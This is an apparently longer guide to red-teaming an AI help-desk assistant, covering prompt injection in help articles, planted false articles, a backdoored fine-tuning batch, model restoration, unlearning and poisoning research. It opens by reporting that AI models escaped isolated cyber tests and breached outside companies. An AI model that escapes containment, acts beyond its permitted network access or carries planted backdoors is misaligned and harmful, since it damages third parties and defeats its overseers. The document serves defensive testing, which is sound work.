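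Nobody noticed the earliest incidents for at least 12 weeks. They dated from April, and Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations that day, identified all three incidents by 24 July, and notified the organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

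Security operations staff could probably have shortened this delay a great deal by setting an alert for every outgoing connection from the test network. That alert would be useless on an office network, which connects to the outside world all day, but an isolated test network should make no outgoing connections, so even one is worth an alert. Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the breaches in six of them, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

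How much damage an alert would have prevented depends on the case. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get a phone number and then an email account before it could publish anything, which would have given an analyst time to step in. A scan of 9,000 targets is also easy to notice. Opus 4.7 would have been harder to catch, because an analyst who saw the fictional company's name in the log might have taken the traffic for part of the exercise. An alert also helps only if somebody is watching and has the authority to stop the run. The test machines were in Irregular's environment, so Anthropic's own security staff may not have been able to see the traffic.

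Blocking all outgoing traffic by default would have been better than an alert because it would have prevented the breaches. But blocks can also fail. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking the settings would not have revealed that vulnerability, and in such a case monitoring is the remaining safeguard.

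Before the first scenario, the invented company's controller can test both layers by having a builder inside the test network try to contact an outside address that the company owns. The attempt should fail, and the security operations staff should report seeing it. Fictional websites in the exercise should also have names ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

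### What to measure

The participants need to define their measures before the attack, or they will be tempted to choose definitions that make the results look good. Six measures are enough for most scenarios.

- The attack success rate is the number of attempts that reach the stated goal, divided by all attempts.
- The detection rate is the share of attacks that a defender recognises as attacks within an agreed time.
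- The time to detect runs from the red team's first action until a defender recognises the attack.
- The time to contain runs from that moment until the attack no longer works, which the red team confirms by trying again.
- The time to restore runs from the controller's order to restore until the system passes its checks.
- The change in clean performance is the score on a fixed set of ordinary questions after a repair, minus the score before it.

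An attack that the blue team misses has no detection time, so it is left out of the average time to detect. A blue team that finds one attack in five minutes and misses nine would look faster than one that finds all ten in an hour each. A report should therefore always give the average time with the detection rate.

Measuring an attack's success rate takes many attempts because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. OWASP AI Exchange therefore tells testers to run each test several times and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. If an attack works one time in 20, a single attempt will miss it 95% of the time, and ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. The red team would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. An attacker who can keep asking can still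 succeed with a low success rate, and OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a rare result if its consequences are serious.

Even 100 attempts give only an estimate. A common way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

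For 35 successes in 100 attempts, this gives a range from 26% to 45%. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If the red team asks 20 different questions five times each, some questions may work nearly every time and others almost never. In the extreme case, the team has only 20 independent observations, and 7 successes out of 20 give a range from 18% to 57%. The team then learns more from adding questions than from repeating the same ones.

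### A hostile instruction in a help article

The builders first measure the baseline. They ask the assistant 200 ordinary questions, and it answers 180 (90%) correctly. The red team asks the 20 questions it will use in the attack, five times each, and the link never appears. Someone also types an openly hostile question to check that the filter blocks it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this kind of check because, without it, nobody can tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

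The red team uses an ordinary employee's account to add a hidden instruction to an article. It doesn't paste the text straight into the model's input, because that would skip steps a real attack has to get through. Once the system has indexed the article, the red team checks that it turns up in searches. If it didn't, the red team couldn't tell from a failed attack whether the model obeys such instructions.

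The red team then asks its 100 questions, and 35 answers contain the link. The blue team has an hour to find the attack and gets no alerts. The analysts know when the questions arrived, so they can find the answers in the log, but the log doesn't show which articles the assistant retrieved. A builder explains that the filter screens only employees' questions, not the articles. In ten minutes the company has learned that it needs a log of retrieved articles and that its filter is in the wrong place.

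When the hour is up, the controller shows the article to the blue team and starts the clock for containment. The builders delete the article within five minutes, but the red team asks again and still gets the link, because the system has cached a copy. Clearing the cache brings the time to contain to 25 minutes, instead of the five minutes the blue team would have recorded without the second attempt.

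The builders repair the system by applying the filter to retrieved articles as well. The red team puts its article back and repeats the same 100 questions, and 6 succeed (range 3% to 12%). The improvement is too large to be luck, but the builders had just seen these attacks. The red team therefore spends another hour rewording the instruction and gets 18 successes in 100 (range 12% to 27%). DNB treats repeating attacks to check improvements as optional, which may be fine when the repair is closing a network port. A repair to a language model often only lowers the success rate, so the repeat should be compulsory and include some new wording.

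The repair also makes the assistant less accurate on ordinary questions. It now answers 172 of the 200 correctly, down four percentage points. Help articles are full of instructions, such as telling the reader to delete an old profile, and the filter mistakes some of them for attacks. Ten answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the repair made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the harm is probably real. The managers responsible for the assistant must decide whether the protection is worth this harm, and they can do so after the exercise.

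The controller then orders the builders to restore the reference model and everything around it, including the original filter, so that the repair doesn't carry over into the next scenario. This takes 40 minutes. If the company wants to continue with the repaired version, it has to record that version as a new reference and measure the baseline again.

### False articles in the document store

A false article gives the wrong phone number for password resets in the same style as the real articles, and it contains no instruction for a filter to catch. The red team plants ten of these articles, each about a different office, and asks ten questions about each. One article would be enough to measure how often the assistant repeats the number, but it would give the blue team only one chance to detect anything.

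The assistant retrieves the false article in 60 of the 100 attempts and gives the false number in 48 of those 60. Recording both figures helps with the repair, because better instructions to the model could reduce how often it repeats the false number but not how often the search returns the article.

The blue team finds the first false article after 50 minutes by going through recent edits, and has found four of the ten when its two hours run out. That is a detection rate of 40%, but with only ten articles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. The controller then shows the blue team the other six, and removing all ten takes 15 minutes.

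The builders fix this by holding any edit to an article about passwords until the article's owner approves it. When the red team tries again, all ten edits stay in the queue and none of the 100 answers contains a false phone number. These answers don't count as 100 successful defences, because the owners had heard about the exercise that morning and were unlikely to approve a strange phone number. The retest shows that the queue holds edits back, but not whether a busy owner would read them before approving them.

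### A corrupted fine-tuning batch

Attacking the fine-tuning takes much longer, because the attack has no effect until the builders train the model. Suppose a training run takes six hours. The company needs one run on a clean batch, one on a corrupted batch and one after the repair, or 18 hours in total. DNB expects the short form of purple teaming at Dutch banks to last about eight hours and the full form usually two or three days. The builders therefore have to do much of the training overnight, on separate copies of the reference model.

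The company needs the run on the clean batch because fine-tuning changes a model even when nobody has tampered with the data. If it compared the poisoned model only with last month's version, it could not separate the effect of the attack from that of a month's new conversations.

The red team uses its employee accounts to hold conversations and rate them as helpful, and 40 of these conversations end up in a batch of 2,000. The analysts and a builder check the batch and, after three hours, notice that a few accounts have contributed far more than the others. Outside an exercise, the builders would throw out the suspicious conversations. Here they block the batch from the live training process, which takes ten minutes, and then train on it anyway using the isolated copy, to find out what would have happened if the check had failed.

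When a question contains the rare phrase, the model trained on the corrupted batch waives the identity check in 72 of 100 attempts, while the model trained on the clean batch does so in one. On the 200 ordinary questions, the corrupted model gets 178 right and the clean one 181, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking a model against its normal performance tests to detect lasting changes from poisoning. Such a check could reveal crude damage, but it would miss this backdoor because none of the ordinary questions contains the phrase.

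To fix this, the builders limit how many conversations one account can contribute. Nine of the 40 corrupted conversations still get into the next batch, and the attack succeeds in 11 of 100 attempts. The company has trained only one model on each batch, so the ranges in the table show variation between answers, not between training runs. Restoring the model takes 90 minutes, mostly to reload and check the weights.

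| Invented results | Hostile instruction | False articles | Corrupted batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before repair | 35 of 100 (26–45%) | 48 of 100 (38–58%) | 72 of 100 (63–80%) |
| Attack success after repair | 6 of 100 (3–12%); 18 of 100 (12–27%) with new wording | 0 of 100; no false article reached the store | 11 of 100 (6–19%) |
| Detection rate before repair | 0 of 100 attempts | 4 of 10 articles | 1 of 1 batch |
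| Time to detect | Not found within 1 hour | 50 minutes for the first; 6 not found within 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Time to contain | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to restore | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Change in clean performance after repair | −4 points | −0.5 points | −0.5 points, compared with the clean batch |

The detection results count different things, so the company could not act on a combined figure of 5 detections out of 111. The 100 attempts with the hostile instruction all came from one planted article, so the blue team missed one article, not 100 separate attacks. The single batch it caught would have affected every employee who used the phrase for a month.

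## What has to be restored between scenarios, and how is it checked?

The help-desk results are comparable only because the builders put the assistant back into the same state before each scenario. That state, called the reference model, consists of the recorded version of the model and everything around it that affects its answers or the defenders' alerts. Restoring the system means returning it to this state and checking that it got there. Copying the weights back is usually easier than remembering to reset the cached answer, the agent's saved note or the alert setting that somebody changed that morning.

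### How one attack distorts the next result

Suppose the company adds a fourth scenario, in which a member of the red team poses as a manager in a hurry and tries to talk the assistant into resetting a colleague's password without an identity check. Against the reference model, this works in 12 of 100 attempts. Suppose also that the builders forgot to restore the assistant after the scenario with the corrupted fine-tuning batch, so the red team is talking to a model that has learned to waive identity checks. The same 100 attempts now succeed 30 times, even though none of them contains the rare phrase. The company would report a 30% success rate for the hurried manager and wrongly attribute to this attack the 18 percentage points caused by the corrupted fine-tuning.

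The gap is too large to be due to chance, though with 100 attempts on each side its true size could be from about 7 to 29 points. It would also make the test of a repair misleading. If the builders add an instruction that has no effect and happen to restore the model before the retest, the success rate falls from 30% to 12%, and the instruction seems to have stopped more than half of the attacks.

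Carry-over can also make an attack look weaker if a stricter filter from an earlier repair is still in place. It can distort the defenders' results as well. For example, an analyst might find an article left over from the previous scenario, and the controller might record it as a detection for the current one.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of interference between two backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, acting as an agent that could handle files, email and bank transfers. They first trained in a backdoor that linked a trigger, such as a place name or a request in French, to an action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Then they trained a second backdoor into the same model. In 115 such runs, the second training erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. In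 the other runs, the first backdoor survived fully (15), survived partly (10) or was "rerouted" (19). The paper does not label these three figures, but they are presumably percentages, since they add up to 44.

Rerouting would cause the most confusion in an exercise. The first trigger still works, but it now sets off the second backdoor's action, so a phrase that used to make the agent delete a file makes it transfer money. A red team that ran two poisoning scenarios in a row without restoring the model might also find the first backdoor gone and wrongly conclude that a repair removed it. The exact rates come from one fairly small model and probably won't hold elsewhere, but builders can't assume that a new attack overwrites the old one or that both will keep working as planted.

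### What to record

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide to protecting AI systems while they are being built, advises builders to record checksums of the approved weights after training and compare them before deployment and after every update. The checks should also cover the model's vocabulary files, configuration and the code that runs it, because a change to any of these can change what the model does. For agents, OWASP adds system prompts, the agent's own settings, and the data and reward functions used to shape behaviour after the main training. An exercise needs a longer list of items to restore and check, because it also measures the defenders.

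| State to record | What it contains | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The model's numbers; an adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an otherwise unchanged model | A backdoor, or generally looser behaviour |
| Training data and its order | The examples, their labels or ratings, and the sequence in which training uses them | Poisoned examples that enter the next training run |
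| Optimiser state | Running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight | The pull of poisoned examples on later training |
| Preprocessing | Code that cleans the data, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads | A changed rule that lets hostile text through |
| Document store | Documents, editing rights and the search index | Planted articles, or index entries for deleted ones |
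| Agent memory | Notes kept between steps or sessions | Instructions that the agent saved during an attack |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the builders place before every conversation | An emergency instruction added as a repair |
| Filters | The screening models, rules and settings | A stricter or looser setting |
| Alert thresholds | The levels at which monitoring tools raise an alert | Extra sensitivity left from the last attack |
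| Caches | Stored copies of answers and retrieved passages | Answers from before the restore |
| Software versions | Libraries, drivers and the program that runs the model, with its settings | An update that changes answers halfway through the exercise |

Alert thresholds can be hard to restore because some monitoring tools learn. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) describes two competitions that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran for AI-based security products. Most of the products that watched network traffic needed several weeks to learn what was normal before they could spot anything unusual. If a tool like this keeps learning during a purple exercise, it may learn to treat the first attack as normal traffic. The security operations staff therefore have to save the tool's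 learned state as well as its settings.

The optimiser state needs to be restored only if a scenario continues an earlier training run. It can take up more room than the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps two more numbers for each weight, usually at four bytes each, which adds 64 gigabytes. A company that starts each monthly fine-tuning with a fresh optimiser doesn't need to save this state, and one that trains only an adapter has far less of it to save.

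### From snapshot to behavioural test

The restore has five steps.

1. Before the red team gets access, the builders take a snapshot, a complete copy of everything on the list. They stop the system from writing new data while they copy it, or the search index may end up newer than the documents.
2. They run a program that computes a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code that depends on every bit of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, the most common kind. The controller then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Without a signature, someone who could alter the weights might be able to alter the recorded hash as well.
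3. After the scenario, the builders save the altered system if anyone wants to study it, load the snapshot and restart every program. A server that nobody restarts may go on using the old weights from its working memory.
4. They compute the hashes again and compare them with the signed list. The exercise stops if any of them differ.
5. They run a fixed behavioural test and compare the results with the baseline.

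For the help-desk assistant, the behavioural test would include the 200 ordinary questions, the openly hostile question that the filter should block, and a harmless event that should raise an alert. It should also check for whatever the last scenario planted. After the corrupted-batch scenario, the red team asks 100 questions containing the rare phrase. The poisoned model waived the identity check in 72 of them, so a failed restore would be obvious. Defenders recovering from a real attack can seldom run this test, because they don't know the trigger.

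Oak Ridge automated this cycle in a competition for malware detectors. The laboratory presented each product with 100,000 files, half of them harmless. An infection from one file could have affected the result for the next, so the laboratory tested each file in its own virtual machine. Starting the machine, having the product examine the file, running the file, and collecting the results took a minute each. The laboratory then reset the machine from a snapshot held in memory, which was faster than loading a clean copy from disk. By running about 2,000 machines at once, Nichols and colleagues cut the time per product from a year to about 16 hours.

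Before each full test, they also ran about 1,500 representative files to catch wrong settings and software failures, and they checked again at the end before resetting the range. The clocks on some machines still drifted, and the team had to correct the times during scoring. In a purple exercise, a wrong clock would make the time to detect and the time to contain inaccurate, so the controller should check the clocks after every restore.

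Resetting a virtual machine restores only what is inside it. The help-desk assistant's documents may be in a separate database and its logs on a third machine, and someone has to restore those too.

### What each check misses

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded it, but not that the file was clean at the time. If a real attacker had poisoned the help-desk model in March and the company recorded its reference in April, every restore would bring the backdoor back and every hash would match. Comparisons between scenarios would still be fair, since every scenario would start from the same flawed model, but they wouldn't reveal the flaw. A signature has the same limit, because it only adds who approved the file.

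The company can reduce this risk by finding out where the base model came from and reviewing the fine-tuning data before it chooses a reference. If it has an older version that it trusts, it could also compare the model with that version to look for planted changes.

A hash also can't reveal a change in anything nobody listed. If a training set is a list of web addresses, for example, the pages can change while the addresses stay the same. OWASP therefore recommends hashing the individual entries, which for linked data has to mean the pages or images themselves. Conversely, a database may rewrite its files every time it starts, so the hashes differ although no document has changed. In that case, the builders can export the documents in a fixed order and hash the export.

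The behavioural test can find problems that the hashes missed, such as a cache or an old program still running. But like the performance check after the corrupted batch, it misses any backdoor whose trigger isn't among its questions. Scores also vary by chance, so if the baseline is 180 correct answers, a perfectly restored assistant might score 177 or 184. The builders should run the test several times before the exercise to learn how much the score varies. A small change in the model could affect the score by less than that variation, so a good score isn't a reason to ignore a hash that differs.

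### Why reload a saved version instead of cleaning the altered one

An engineer could also keep the altered model and try to train the attack out of it. Researchers call this machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. The evidence that unlearning removes poison is mixed, but it is appealing because retraining a large model from scratch is so expensive.

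*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) reported the most thorough early test, which went badly. It tested eight unlearning methods on two models: ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures, and a version of the language model GPT-2 with 355 million weights, trained on 25,000 film reviews. The researchers poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the examples. Some attacks lowered accuracy in general, some made the model misjudge chosen inputs, and one added faint noise that had no visible effect but left a measurable trace in the model. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and a generous computing allowance of up to 10% of what the original training had used.

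None of the methods matched retraining against all three kinds of attack. In the attack on general accuracy, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without them gave 89.2%. The best method continued training on the clean images and reached 86.7%, but it typically failed against the other two kinds of attack. Some methods lowered accuracy further. One that retrained only the last layers from scratch ended at 43.3%, and one that tried to reverse the learning from the poisoned images fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

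A repaired model could regain good accuracy while the targeted attack still worked. Most of the methods also did well on a standard test that tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, but the noise showed that none had fully removed the poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in a direction that training on clean examples hardly affects. They checked this only on much simpler models, so it remains a hypothesis for large networks.

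According to Huang and colleagues' summary of *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), some backdoors in language models persisted through training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them). Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their backdoor triggers better. Teams running an exercise therefore have a reason to distrust a model even if it has behaved well since its last round of safety training.

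Later work is more hopeful, with some gaps. *MUBox* (2025) looked at image classifiers again and reported that success varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put up to eight backdoors into each of six language models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. This often weakened other backdoors. In one model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived unless the training targeted them directly.

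Bouger and colleagues also continued training on clean text alone as a control. After 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), the backdoors worked as well as before. The run was short, and a longer one might have weakened them, but builders have little evidence that ordinary fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

The backdoor experiments by Huang and colleagues included a defence on the same principle. The defender, who doesn't know the attacker's trigger, trains a second backdoor into the model and then removes it, hoping this also removes the unknown one. In 35 of 40 runs, the unknown attack's success rate fell below 5%. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together and the defender knew one of the triggers, removing that backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others. These are good results for a company that has found a suspicious model and has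 no better version to restore.

Cleaning isn't reliable enough to restore a reference model. Five failures in 40 are too many when the next measurement depends on the result, and an attack success rate under 5% may not be zero. In the cleaned model whose inner layers the researchers examined, traces of the original trigger were still visible although the model behaved normally. One form of the cleaning training also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Even if cleaning removed the attack completely, the next scenario would start from a third model, neither the reference nor the poisoned one. Reloading the reference avoids these problems because it restores the same weights, which the builders can verify with a hash.

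Researchers looking for methods that use less compute treat returning to a saved version as the standard to match. *RapidUn* (2025) tests quick ways to clean a poisoned Llama-3-8B and compares them with a strong but compute-heavy reference, restarting from the clean version and fine-tuning on the cleaned data. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the upper bound is returning to the version saved just before the attack and repeating the later training with clean data.

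So why does anyone bother with unlearning? Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, point out that a model goes on learning useful things after the unwanted data arrives, and an old version lacks them. Their method uses the old version in another way. They fine-tune it on the unwanted data alone, record how its weights move, and subtract a multiple of that movement from the current model. If θ is the current model's weights, θ₀ the old version's weights and θ₁ the old version's weights after this fine-tuning, the cleaned model is

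θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α sets the strength of the correction. This often beat other unlearning methods, and it could work even when the old version came from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier in training. A company that discovers in June that someone poisoned its model in January might well want it. In an exercise there is nothing to rescue, because the model has learned nothing since the snapshot that anyone wants to keep.

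Restoring the weights and training data from a snapshot taken before the attack also helps when nobody has a full list of the poisoned examples, because it doesn't require one. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining from scratch fails in this case, because the undiscovered examples put the trigger back into the new model. Existing cleaning methods also get rapidly worse once defenders can identify less than 80% of the manipulated data, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). If the red team planted 40 conversations and its notes listed only 30, the company could identify just 75% of them.

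### Retraining from saved stages

Builders sometimes have to retrain, for example when the poison was already in the data at the time of the snapshot. Planning for this can reduce the computation it takes. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The builders divide the training data into separate shards and train one model on each. Within a shard, they add the data in slices and save the weights before each new slice. To remove an example, they reload the weights saved before its slice and retrain only that shard's model from there. When the system is in use, it chooses each answer by a vote among the models.

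With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

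Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who want their personal data removed, and they left poisoning out of scope. The two cases differ in how the examples are spread across shards. If the 40 corrupted help-desk conversations fall at random into 20 shards, the expected number of shards containing at least one is 20 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), or about 17, so the builders would have to retrain nearly everything. If they kept all of an account's conversations in one shard, an attacker with five accounts could reach at most five shards. Voting is also a difficulty, because it suits a classifier that chooses among ten labels, while 20 language models would give 20 differently worded answers.

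The help-desk company can use the simplest part of the idea, without shards, by saving the model just before each monthly fine-tuning. If a batch turns out to be bad, the builders restore the model saved before it and train again on a corrected batch.

That new model may differ from the one they would have had, because even retraining on identical data may not give identical weights. Training usually starts from random numbers or takes the examples in random order. Builders can record and reuse the order and the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. But training also runs on many processors at once, and they may finish in a different order each time, which can change the order in which their results are added. Because computers round off sums, that order can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001,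 while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over millions of steps, such differences can grow until two models give different answers to the same question.

For this reason, Bourtoule and colleagues require unlearning to produce the same distribution of possible models as training without the deleted data, rather than one particular model. That standard is sensible for privacy, but the next scenario needs one particular model. Builders should therefore save the finished weights as well as the training recipe. If they retrain, the result is a new reference that needs its own hashes and baseline.

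### Where restoring is the wrong choice, or impossible

Real attackers don't start over after each success. Someone who has poisoned the help-desk model in March will use it in April, and the hurried manager scenario will then succeed 30% of the time. That figure is wrong for the scenario on its own but correct when it follows the poisoning. A company that estimated the risk of a whole campaign from separate scenarios would give the last step a 12% chance of success, which is too low.

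The company should therefore also run one linked campaign without restoring between the steps. It makes sense to do this last, after recording the separate results, and to start from a fresh copy of the reference. The builders take a snapshot after every step so the red team can return to any point and try another route, and the controller reports the campaign's results separately. The difference between 12% and 30% is then evidence of how the two attacks work together. However, one campaign tests only one path, and an attacker might combine the steps differently.

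People can't be restored either, because they remember earlier scenarios. Analysts who caught the corrupted batch by counting conversations per account will count them again next time, and the red team will have learned how the search ranks articles. This affects detection rates and times most. It affects attack success rates less, provided the red team writes its questions before the first scenario and doesn't change them.

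Changing the order of the scenarios helps if there are several teams. With three scenarios and three shifts of analysts, one shift can take them in the order A, B, C, the next in the order B, C, A and the last in the order C, A, B. Each scenario then takes each position once, so general practice benefits all three equally. But B always comes straight after A unless it comes first, so anything A teaches about B still distorts the result. Using all six possible orders would fix that, but it would require six groups of analysts, which few companies can spare. A company with a single team can at least start with the scenario in which surprise matters most, or bring in analysts who missed the earlier ones.

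Many companies don't hold the weights of the model they use. They send each question to a supplier, who may update the model, change a filter or withdraw a version without much notice. A company in this position can still restore its own documents, prompts, filters and memory, but it can't take a snapshot of the supplier's model or compute its hash. If the supplier also does the fine-tuning, the company can ask for the same training again but may get a slightly different model.

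At best, the company can record the exact version name, settings and time of every run, and repeat the baseline before and after each scenario. If the two baselines clearly differ, the result in between isn't reliable. If they agree, that is still weaker evidence than a matching hash. With 100 attempts each time, a rise in the hurried manager's success from 12% to 18% could easily be chance. The red team can learn more from the same number of questions by alternating between an attacked copy of the company's system and an untouched one, both connected to the same supplier. A change by the supplier then affects both copies at about the same time, so the difference between them still measures the effect of the attack, unless the change makes the attack itself easier or harder.

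This works for planted instructions and false articles, which the company stores in its own systems. To run a poisoning scenario, the company must be able to control the model's training and undo it. If the supplier allows neither, the company can run the scenario on an open model of similar size, and should make clear in its report that the result is for that model.

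## What can a poisoning test show?

In most poisoning tests, researchers add the poison to the training data themselves, train a model, and count how often the planted behaviour appears. A high count shows that the model can learn the behaviour from such data. It doesn't show that an outsider could have got the data into the training set, or that anyone using the finished product would encounter the behaviour.

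### Four questions about one attack

For a poisoning attack to do harm, the answers to four separate questions all have to be yes.

- Can the attacker reach the data? Someone has to edit a web page that the developer will copy, contribute conversations to a fine-tuning batch, or break into the company's storage.
- Does the poison pass the filters? Developers remove duplicates, spam and badly written text before training, and some also look for tampering.
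- Does the model learn it? A few bad examples among millions may have no effect.
- Does the effect survive to deployment? Developers usually train a model further before they release it.

A tester who copies poisoned files into the training folder assumes that an attacker can reach the data. If the filters have already run, the tester also assumes that they would miss the poison. Both assumptions can be sensible. For example, a company that buys data from contractors may only want to know how much damage a dishonest contractor could do. But the result depends on these assumptions, so readers need to know them.

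The help-desk company's corrupted batch let it answer more of these questions than most tests do. The red team reached the data through ordinary employee accounts, but the check on the batch caught the poison. Training on the batch anyway showed that the model could learn the behaviour. Employees use the model straight after fine-tuning, so no later training would have removed the behaviour. A report that gave only the 72% success rate would omit that the company had stopped the attack.

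One successful attack outside the laboratory can be enough to answer all four questions, but only for that case. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put hostile text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, was trained on that text, and users could then bypass the model's restrictions. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed, so we can't tell from this case how often such attacks work.

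### From a web page to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a hostile comment on a website would end up in pre-training data, the huge body of text a language model learns from in the first and longest stage of its training. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, without posting anything online. They then put the copies through the text extraction and filters used to build a real training set.

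About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying the stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

so about one attempt in 750 would succeed. This estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, and logins and moderators would lower it. Even so, 0.13% of the archive's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3, a large public training collection.

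The same method ruled out online advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, because an advert's content doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract. A tester who pasted an advert straight into the training data might find that the model learned from it, but that result wouldn't help the company assess the risk from adverts.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison designed to make a model produce nonsense or repeat instructions, but left the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims intact. So whether a filter works depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

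### The 250 documents

The best-known result on whether models learn from poison comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI). Earlier experiments had usually set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so at a fixed share an attacker would need more poison for a larger model. This study fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

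They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated every setting with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

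The attack aimed only to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already noticeably damaged.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell more than twentyfold with little change in the effect. The number needed for this goal therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it did not noticeably grow with model size.

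Souly and colleagues then checked the result in other settings. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted this formula to the Llama results:

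success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*),

where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. With the formula, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a 50% success rate from about 17 to about 20, which is why the title says "near-constant" rather than "constant". The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

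The main experiment answers only one of the four questions, whether the model learns. The researchers put the documents into the data themselves, and they state that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish. When they gave the poisoned Pythia model a simple imitation of safety training, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The attack's goal, making the model produce gibberish, also suited the experiment because gibberish is easy to measure at any time. By contrast, researchers can't tell whether a backdoor has broken a model's safety rules until the model has been trained to follow some, because a model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Anthropic accordingly limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

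Others have extrapolated the 250-document result much further. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, for a model with 5 trillion weights and a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, still only 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation is a useful warning about filters, but it assumes that the number of poisoned documents that must reach the model stays constant, even for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. Graf and colleagues start from the same 250 documents and estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. Their own test of rewriting suggests that this particular poison, gibberish, would not survive if the developer rewrites web text.

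### What later work changed

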